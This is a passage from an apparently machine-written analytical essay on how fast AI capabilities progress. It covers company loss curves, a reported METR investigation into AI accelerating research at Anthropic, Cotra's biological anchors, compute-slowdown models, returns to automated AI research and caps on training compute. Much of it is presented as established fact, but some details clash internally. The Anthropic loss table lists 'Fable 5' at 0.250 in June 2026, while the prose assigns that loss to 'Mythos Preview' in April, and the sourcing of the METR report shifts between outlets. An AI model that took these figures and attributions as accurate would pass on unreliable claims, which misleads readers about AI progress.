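That is a little surprising, because Pachocki expects a given fall in loss to be worth more as models approach the lowest possible value. METR also found that OpenAI's capability scores had accelerated much less than its improvement in loss, according to 凤凰网. Some of the fall in loss may therefore be specific to code or to this test. Or better pretraining and better reinforcement learning may partly replace each other, so that their combined gain is smaller than the sum of the two. One comparison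 between models trained so differently can't distinguish these explanations.

Gains after pretraining depend on computation as well as methods. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation because the model attempts each task many times, and long reasoning uses a lot too. OpenAI has not published how much computation o1 and o3 used in these stages, so the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 shows when in training the improvement happened, but not whether hardware or better methods caused it.

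### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan also published Anthropic's losses. Anthropic measures loss on different text and in different units than OpenAI does, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared.

| Claude model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
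| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, scores sometimes rose without any change in loss. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss, but their scores differ by 10.5 points. Scores are harder to compare between the two companies, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

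Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster, but the change was much smaller than OpenAI's. It fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then by 0.025 a year until Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026. From April to November it fell at a rate of 0.043 a year, about 2.4 times the first rate, compared with a sevenfold change in METR's fit for OpenAI.

Even the 2.4-fold speed-up may be an overestimate, because the last data point is an internal model and the earlier ones are released models. If Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview two months before April, for instance, the most recent rate would be 0.033 a year and the speed-up would be less than twofold.

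Anthropic's curve is smoother than OpenAI's, which supports gw's explanation that OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining and was catching up. If a general breakthrough in pretraining had caused OpenAI's steep fall, Anthropic's curve would probably show a similar fall, since researchers move between companies and ideas spread. However, a breakthrough that OpenAI kept secret would produce the same difference.

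Kaplan believes that algorithmic progress has been so fast that it now dominates the growth in capability, and that total training compute has become a much worse indicator of what a model can do than its loss. The main public evidence for this is the disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan gave no figure for the share that methods contributed, and "algorithmic" presumably includes better data.

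### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. These dates appear in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's report. Anthropic gave them internal benchmark scores, measures of training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees. In a few cases, it withheld data it considered too sensitive.

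METR found, in a report quoted by thezvi, that AECI scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was slightly more cautious in its overall judgment. It thought progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

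METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. That finding concerns only the progress beyond what the old pace would have produced. If compute kept growing at its old rate, it could still have produced much of the rest.

METR thought AI doing research and development was probably responsible for most of the added progress, though other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.45 times the old one if AI accounted for just over half of the increase from 1 to 1.9, but to only about 1.2 times if AI accounted for 80%.

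The evidence for how much AI contributed to the speed-up is weaker than the evidence for the speed-up itself. In surveys and interviews, staff reported large benefits from AI. METR calls these reports consistent with a doubling of pace but hard to interpret. Staff said the benefit came mainly from AI assisting researchers, not working alone. People can easily misjudge how much a tool speeds them up, and finishing individual tasks faster may not speed up a whole project by the same amount.

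This share is also larger than the share OpenAI attributes to automation, but the two statements need not conflict. OpenAI was explaining pretraining loss, and METR was explaining benchmark scores, which also rise with reinforcement learning. A better pretraining method takes longer to affect a finished model than better reinforcement learning does, so AI's contribution would show up in benchmark scores first. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that it takes three to six months longer.

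Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions cover the detailed description of the data, the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and at least one explanation for the speed-up. dprkay points to an interview in which an Anthropic researcher gives a favoured interpretation, and the published text has only a note that a factor other than AI was redacted. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

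METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and it admits that the public now has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. Readers can partly check the AECI trend, but not METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the change.

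### Other ways to draw the line

The trend depends on which models one includes. According to Mowshowitz, an estimate in an earlier Anthropic document was about 1.7, and adding more internal models raised it to 1.9. If one counts only public models, one can argue that scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest type of model, and otherwise grew at the old rate.

dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. On that reading, progress for much of 2026 was about 1.5 times as fast as before and only recently reached 2 times. Anthropic's later scores don't settle the matter. Its unreleased models rose from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November, a rate of 42 points a year, but from September to November the rate was 27. METR's new trend is about 29 points a year, so three points this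 close together are too few to tell a steeper line from noise.

A jump would also weaken the finding about compute. Suppose a company's largest possible training run grows steadily, but it trains two models well below that limit and then one at the limit. Scores will jump even though the limit has grown no faster than usual. dprkay suggests that this may have happened with Mythos Preview, if the Opus models released around the same time used less compute than expected from the trend. METR saw training-compute data that could test this but could not publish them.

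Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. But staff numbers were presumably growing before October 2025 too, so hiring explains a speed-up only if they grew faster afterward or the new researchers were unusually productive.

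AI that does research also needs hardware. dprkay estimates from OpenAI's published chart that daily AI spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500. OpenAI's cost may be a tenth of that if the figure uses customer prices. Even so, part of the gain that METR credits to AI doing research comes from computing power used to run models instead of training them. Under the usual accounting, the result would count as better algorithms.

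### Reasoning models arriving late

Anthropic's speed-up may also be one that OpenAI went through earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning. METR estimates a speed-up of almost the same size for Anthropic, but starting eighteen months later. If Anthropic adopted these methods more slowly, comparing it with its own past would show an acceleration in late 2025 that had little to do with AI doing research.

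A rough comparison of AECI scores suggests that a delayed gain from reasoning could account for most of the extra progress in the first year. OpenAI gained 22 points at nearly constant loss between GPT-4o and o3. Anthropic had gained only 10.5 points this way by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it could have had another 11.5 to gain. METR's estimates imply gains of about 14 points a year above the old trend.

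Reinforcement learning can't explain why Anthropic's pretraining loss also began to fall faster, because it happens after pretraining. The timing also fits poorly, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025. Some of the gain therefore falls within the slow period that METR used for comparison, which would have made the later acceleration look smaller.

If Anthropic's faster pace lasts, that would not rule out the late-arrival explanation, because the change Epoch AI found around the arrival of reasoning models was a faster rate of progress. METR's view that other causes mattered a good deal in late 2025 is also compatible with that explanation. Comparing how much compute Anthropic put into reinforcement learning before and after October 2025 would be much more informative, but Anthropic has not published those figures.

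## What the split means for forecasts

Suppose that some new ability requires a thousand times more effective compute than today's leading models have. The wait depends on which inputs keep growing:

| What grows | Growth factor per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that doubles every eighteen months | 1.59 | 15 |
| Algorithmic efficiency alone | 3 | 6.3 |
| Training compute alone | 5 | 4.3 |
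| Both | 15 | 2.6 |

Each time is ln 1,000 divided by ln g, where g is the growth factor. A forecaster using the eighteen-month figure would expect to wait almost six times as long as one using the bottom row.

While both inputs stay on trend, the split doesn't affect the forecast date. Someone who thinks efficiency grows fourfold a year and compute 3.75-fold would also forecast 2.6 years. The split matters when one input departs from its trend. For example, if companies stopped increasing their budgets but price-performance kept growing 49% a year, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year and the same gain would take 4.6 years.

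The two middle rows assume that each input would keep its pace without the other. That assumption fails because some algorithmic improvements yield more at larger scale. Using an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' scaling results, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training compute grew. If developers had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout, it would have risen only 155-fold. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months with growing compute, but would have doubled about every 13 months with fixed compute. At the slower rate, a thousandfold gain from algorithms alone would take about 11 years instead of 6.

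Even 11 years could be too short, because most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer. If that switch accounted for a factor of 50 at this scale, everything else improved performance by a factor of about 3 in eight years, and a thousandfold gain at that pace would take about half a century. But the result depends on the fixed amount of compute chosen, and 10¹⁸ FLOP is tiny by current standards. The calculation also uses pretraining loss, so it leaves out most of what developers have gained from better data and reinforcement learning.

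Even if only compute grows, a thousandfold gain in effective compute comes sooner when the benefit of better algorithms increases with scale. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, growing a Transformer's compute fivefold a year increases its effective compute relative to LSTMs about 9.3-fold a year, so the thousandfold gain takes 3.1 years instead of 4.3.

### Cotra's biological anchors

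The most influential forecast to combine these inputs was a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation such a model would need with 2020 methods and forecast how much computation developers could afford.

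For the requirement, Cotra used the human brain as evidence that general intelligence is possible, and made several guesses at how much computation had gone into "training" it. Epoch AI summarises these guesses, known as biological anchors, as follows:

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
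| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of the above are too low | – | 10% |

The feedback time is how much experience the model needs before the results show whether a change made it better or worse. With longer feedback times, the model needs more data for each lesson, so the requirement rises.

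Cotra projected three trends that affect affordability. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. Together, these trends would multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year after 2025 (1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32). The model gave a probability of about 8% that developers could afford a transformative model by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra chose 2050 as an overall median and moved it to 2040 in 2022.

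### How a low algorithmic rate moved the date

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's forecast with what happened, using a 2025 review by John Crox. Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year at first, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. The forecasts for spending and hardware prices were fairly close. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to be 30% a year and Epoch AI estimated at 200%, a tripling each year. On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for 77% of the shortfall.

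Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for the compute needed to match AlexNet, along with halving times of 13 to 36 months from other fields. Cotra then chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on image benchmarks but not on a transformative model, which did not yet exist. Cotra warned that algorithmic progress had received the least time of any part of the forecasting model. Even the unadjusted 16-month halving time, equivalent to a 1.68-fold gain per year, would have been too slow, because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by then.

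In a simplified version of the model, the forecast date depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. GPT-3 used roughly 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the most heavily weighted anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, it reaches that anchor in about 21 years, by 2041. Raising only the algorithmic rate to 3 times a year moves the date to about 2033, and raising the total rate to 10.7 times a year moves it to 2031. Cotra's own date was later because the full model assumed slower growth after 2025 and included some much higher anchors. When Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model, its date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

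This correction makes the model's growth rates more accurate, but not its anchors, which still span 13 orders of magnitude. That uncertainty matters less when growth is faster, because crossing 13 orders of magnitude takes 23 years at 3.6 times a year and about 13 years at 10.7 times a year.

The mistake was also mainly in the total rather than the split. Cotra expected compute to keep growing, so it would not have mattered if some of the threefold algorithmic gain really came from scale. It would matter much more in a forecast that applied the same threefold rate to a world with no new chips.

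A group of experienced forecasters made nearly the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included questions that match some of Cotra's inputs, and just over 30 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records, answered them. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their answers into Cotra's model:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
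|---|---|---|
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2 years, slowing later | 8.4 years |
| Compute needed for the same result halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Resulting median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, yet their inputs to her model gave a date for transformative AI 40 years later than hers, mainly because they expected so little growth in spending. They were asked about algorithmic progress only in image recognition, so the comparison is loose. Their forecast for the largest training run was already too low by 2023. They would probably have rejected the model anyway, because with their inputs it gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while their own median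 estimate, which used a definition based on economic growth, was 3.75%.

Newer forecasts keep Cotra's structure but base their estimates on measurements of AI instead of the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an AI will be so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The group estimates the effective compute required by extrapolating METR's time horizons, so it still has to estimate how fast compute will grow and algorithms will improve.

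### What happens if compute growth slows

Cotra's trends for hardware and algorithms were separate inputs, so lowering one did not automatically lower the other. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect them. They assume that a model's time horizon, Y, depends only on its effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C:

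Y = F(A × C)

They also assume that algorithmic efficiency improves according to how much compute, E, researchers spend on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β describes how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which means that

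growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

where growth is measured in logarithms. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, the two equations combine to give

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The constant γ describes how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, so ten times as much compute with the same methods makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. One estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95. Multiplying γ by 1 + λ/β gives about 0.89, so horizons grow almost as fast as research compute.

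If research compute quadrupled each year, these constants would make the horizon double every 6.8 months, close to the seven months that METR first measured. If research compute only doubled each year, the horizon would double every 13.6 months. Slower growth in compute slows algorithmic progress as much as it slows the scaling of training, so the whole trend slows in proportion.

Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in 2025. Under those projections, OpenAI's research compute would stay close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grow more slowly. In their model, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years.

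A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period. Suppose the growth rate halves at the start of 2028. A milestone due at the start of 2029 then arrives a year late, in 2030, while one due at the start of 2033 arrives five years late, in 2038.

These delays change when Whitfill and colleagues relax their assumptions. If researchers' labour also matters and staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute lowers the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Diminishing returns to compute would make a bigger difference. In the Llama and Qwen data, the gain from extra compute seems to shrink slightly for the largest models. If that continues, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% success grows from two years to seven. The evidence comes from only these two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated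 most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

The assumption that compute limits algorithmic progress is the most debatable. Kwa and colleagues expect a compute slowdown to slow the growth of time horizons only "somewhat", because companies would put more money into algorithms. That would help if skilled researchers could make up for running fewer experiments, but they can't in Whitfill and colleagues' main model.

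Horizons have grown faster since 2025 without a matching acceleration in compute spending, which also counts against a fixed ratio between the growth of horizons and compute. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from the 27 hours that METR estimated in November 2026, they would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in less than ten months, well before 2029, let alone 2033. Reinforcement learning or AI assistance with research may have changed the relationship, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model would stop working if automated research began to accelerate progress. The published dates look outdated, though a compute slowdown could still delay later milestones more than earlier ones.

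### Returns to research on fixed hardware

The opposite forecast is that AI progress could accelerate without new hardware. Once AI systems can do AI research, better algorithms let the same chips do more research, which leads to still better algorithms. People call this a software intelligence explosion or software-only acceleration. Whether this progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

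Researchers measure the returns to software research with r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. For example, r is 2 if doubling all the effort ever spent on AI research would quadruple efficiency, and 0.5 if it would raise efficiency by a factor of only 1.41.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that doubling efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Past research adds up to one unit of effort, and the AI researchers can now do one unit a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, they get the benefit of new methods only at the end of each step:

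| Step | New effort needed to double the total | Time if r = 2 | Time if r = 1 | Time if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 2 units | 6 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 3 | 4 units | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |

If r is 2, efficiency quadruples at the end of the first year. The next step needs twice as much effort but has four times as many researchers, so it takes half as long. Each later step also takes half as long as the one before, so the infinite series would take 24 months in total. In practice, some limit would stop it, such as the time needed to train a model or the most that any algorithm could achieve.

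If r is 0.5, efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.41 in the first year. Another gain of the same size takes 17 months, even with the larger workforce, because it requires twice the effort. Each later gain takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, the extra researchers just make up for the extra difficulty, and efficiency doubles every year.

The calculation assumes that one kind of efficiency improves both training and running AI systems. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r use training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs finished models. A full measure would include both, and nobody knows whether the two have similar returns.

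It also leaves out improvements in what the researchers can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency provides more AI work from the same compute, but extra copies of an AI don't help with tasks it can't do. Greater capability reduces the number of tasks that need people. If the tasks that need people took 5% of the original research time and AI did the rest instantly, research would go at most 20 times as fast, however many AI researchers a company could run.

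### Two corrections to r

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The ranges are wide and include values above and below 1. Measuring r requires data on the total research effort behind a field's progress, and no one has good records of that. The ratio λ/β is essentially the same quantity as r, and the estimate of it that Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI, 0.95, is just below the threshold of 1.

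Eth and Davidson argue that such estimates are too low because they assume that algorithms improve only threefold a year. Faster progress from the same research effort would mean that each unit of effort achieved more. Anson Ho of Epoch AI now puts progress at around tenfold a year and thinks the correction could raise r several-fold. A simple calculation gives a smaller increase, from 0.95 to about 2, because r compares growth on a logarithmic scale and ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. Ho also notes that progress may have been slower before the recent growth of post-training. If so, combining a recent rate of progress with older data on research effort would make r too high.

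The other correction lowers r. If part of the measured gain came from using more compute with methods that researchers already had, the research effort achieved less than it seemed to. In Forethought's calculation, holding compute fixed leaves about half as many doublings. Halving an r of 2 brings it back to 1:

| Assumption | r |
|---|---|
| Estimate for OpenAI | 0.95 |
| Methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 2.0 |
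| Half of that gain came from scaling compute | 1.0 |

The estimate of r is almost exactly at the threshold of 1, but it is too imprecise to show whether r is above or below it. The tenfold rate includes better data and post-training, while Forethought's correction covers only pretraining. If scale matters less for data and post-training than for pretraining, r stays above 1, but it falls below 1 if scale matters more or if tenfold is an overestimate.

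Forethought also points out that scale dependence makes past progress a less reliable guide, so future progress could be faster or slower than it suggests. Each increase in training compute may make new kinds of improvement available. A company that automated its research and had enough compute for training runs of 10³² FLOP might find many methods that would have been useless at 10²⁷. Past progress at smaller scales doesn't show how many there would be.

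### Whether automated researchers could work around scarce compute

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives the main argument that the feedback could accelerate. AI companies already use AI to write code, analyse papers and generate training data. Future systems may be able to do the whole job, from forming a hypothesis to designing experiments and training a new model. If r is above 1 at that point, the gains from a larger and better AI workforce would exceed the growing difficulty of research, even with no new chips.

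The strongest objection is that research needs experiments as well as researchers. The estimate for OpenAI suggests that labour provides about 67% of the research input and compute 33%. If experimental compute is fixed, doubling AI labour counts as only two-thirds of a doubling in total input. For progress to accelerate, r therefore has to exceed 1.5 rather than 1, so an r of 2 would still be enough.

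Even 1.5 could be too low a threshold, because that calculation assumes that more labour can always partly replace compute. In the version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis that counts near-frontier experiments, labour can hardly replace compute, so a company with a fixed number of chips would soon gain nothing from additional researchers, whatever the value of r.

Chan and colleagues list several ways around the shortage. Researchers could get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, choose approaches that need less compute, or make some advances without experiments. Better software would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency doubled the number of useful experiments that the same chips could run, labour and experiments would grow together, and the threshold for r would return to 1.

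Better algorithms let researchers run experiments with less compute if they mainly need to reproduce a fixed level of performance. They help less if researchers need to test methods at the largest scale, because an experiment of 10²⁶ FLOP takes the same amount of arithmetic however good the algorithms become.

Limited training compute is a further problem, because a company gains little from discovering a scale-dependent method if it can't train models large enough to use it. AI systems doing research would need to find methods that save a great deal of compute at the existing scale, or very many smaller improvements. Ho suspects this would be hard, since human researchers would already have found the easy ones. Better data might be a way around the problem. If AI systems could build better training tasks for one another, they might progress rapidly without larger training runs, though no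 one knows how far this could go.

Ho concludes that a software explosion is less likely than it seemed before accounting for scale dependence, but doesn't rule it out. Ho gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version, in which software improves by five orders of magnitude in a year. Even at the threefold annual rate, that much progress would take more than ten years.

AI appears to have sped up research at Anthropic, according to METR, but this is only limited evidence for a software-only acceleration because Anthropic's compute was growing at the same time and people were still directing the work. A better test would give some research teams more AI labour and others more compute and compare how much each group improved its models.

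### How quickly a compute limit loses its effect

Some proposals would slow AI development by limiting the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a run at the cap after t years is equivalent to a run g^t times larger at the start. To keep the most capable permitted model from improving, regulators would have to divide the cap by g every year.

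The next table shows how long it would take for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to match a present-day model trained with 10²⁶:

| Growth in efficiency per year | Basis | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × | Fixed compute of 10¹⁸ FLOP, from Forethought | 7.2 years |
| 3 × | Common estimate | 4.2 years |
| 10 × | Ho's best guess | 2 years |
| 20 × | Scher's expectation for catching up | 1.5 years |

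Scher's 80% interval in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is 2 to 200 times a year, which gives a range of ten months to more than six years. A regulator can't set a reliable schedule for lowering the cap from estimates that vary this much.

Algorithmic gains that grow with scale weaken a cap on training compute more slowly, because developers who obey the cap can't reach the scale where those gains are largest. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 at 10²⁴ FLOP and by a factor of 100 at 10²⁸. An unrestricted company could eventually gain the full factor of 100, but a developer capped at 10²⁴ FLOP would stay at 3. Past efficiency estimates include the gains from scaling up, so they overstate how fast a fixed cap would lose its effect. Forethought concludes that the case for also banning algorithmic research is weaker than it looked.

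Distillation weakens this conclusion, because developers under a cap could train their models on the outputs of larger ones that already exist or that someone builds outside the agreement. A worldwide cap would therefore probably last longer if it started before anyone had trained a much larger model.

A company under a cap on training runs can still use all its chips for experiments, synthetic data and running AI systems as researchers, so its algorithms may improve almost as fast as before. A company short of chips has to cut back on those activities as well as on training. If compute limits algorithmic progress as much as Whitfill and colleagues assume, restricting chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth in compute.

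A country with limited access to chips can also learn from discoveries made elsewhere. If it has a tenth of its rival's training compute and uses the same methods, it reaches a given level of performance about 2.1 years later when algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, and one year later when it grows tenfold. Scale-dependent methods lengthen the delay because they help the rival's larger models more. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions can slow progress but can't stop it, since methods that work at every scale would still help. The 3.5-fold saving they measured from three such methods equals a little over a year of progress at the threefold rate, so their experiments don't show that a country could offset a large shortage of chips for long.

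Restricting algorithms while compute keeps growing may be harder still. Forethought considers a plan called AI 2040, in which training runs would grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while governments slowed algorithmic progress. A method whose advantage grows with scale is easier to notice in larger training runs. If nobody had invented the Transformer by now, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much at today's scale that researchers could hardly miss it.
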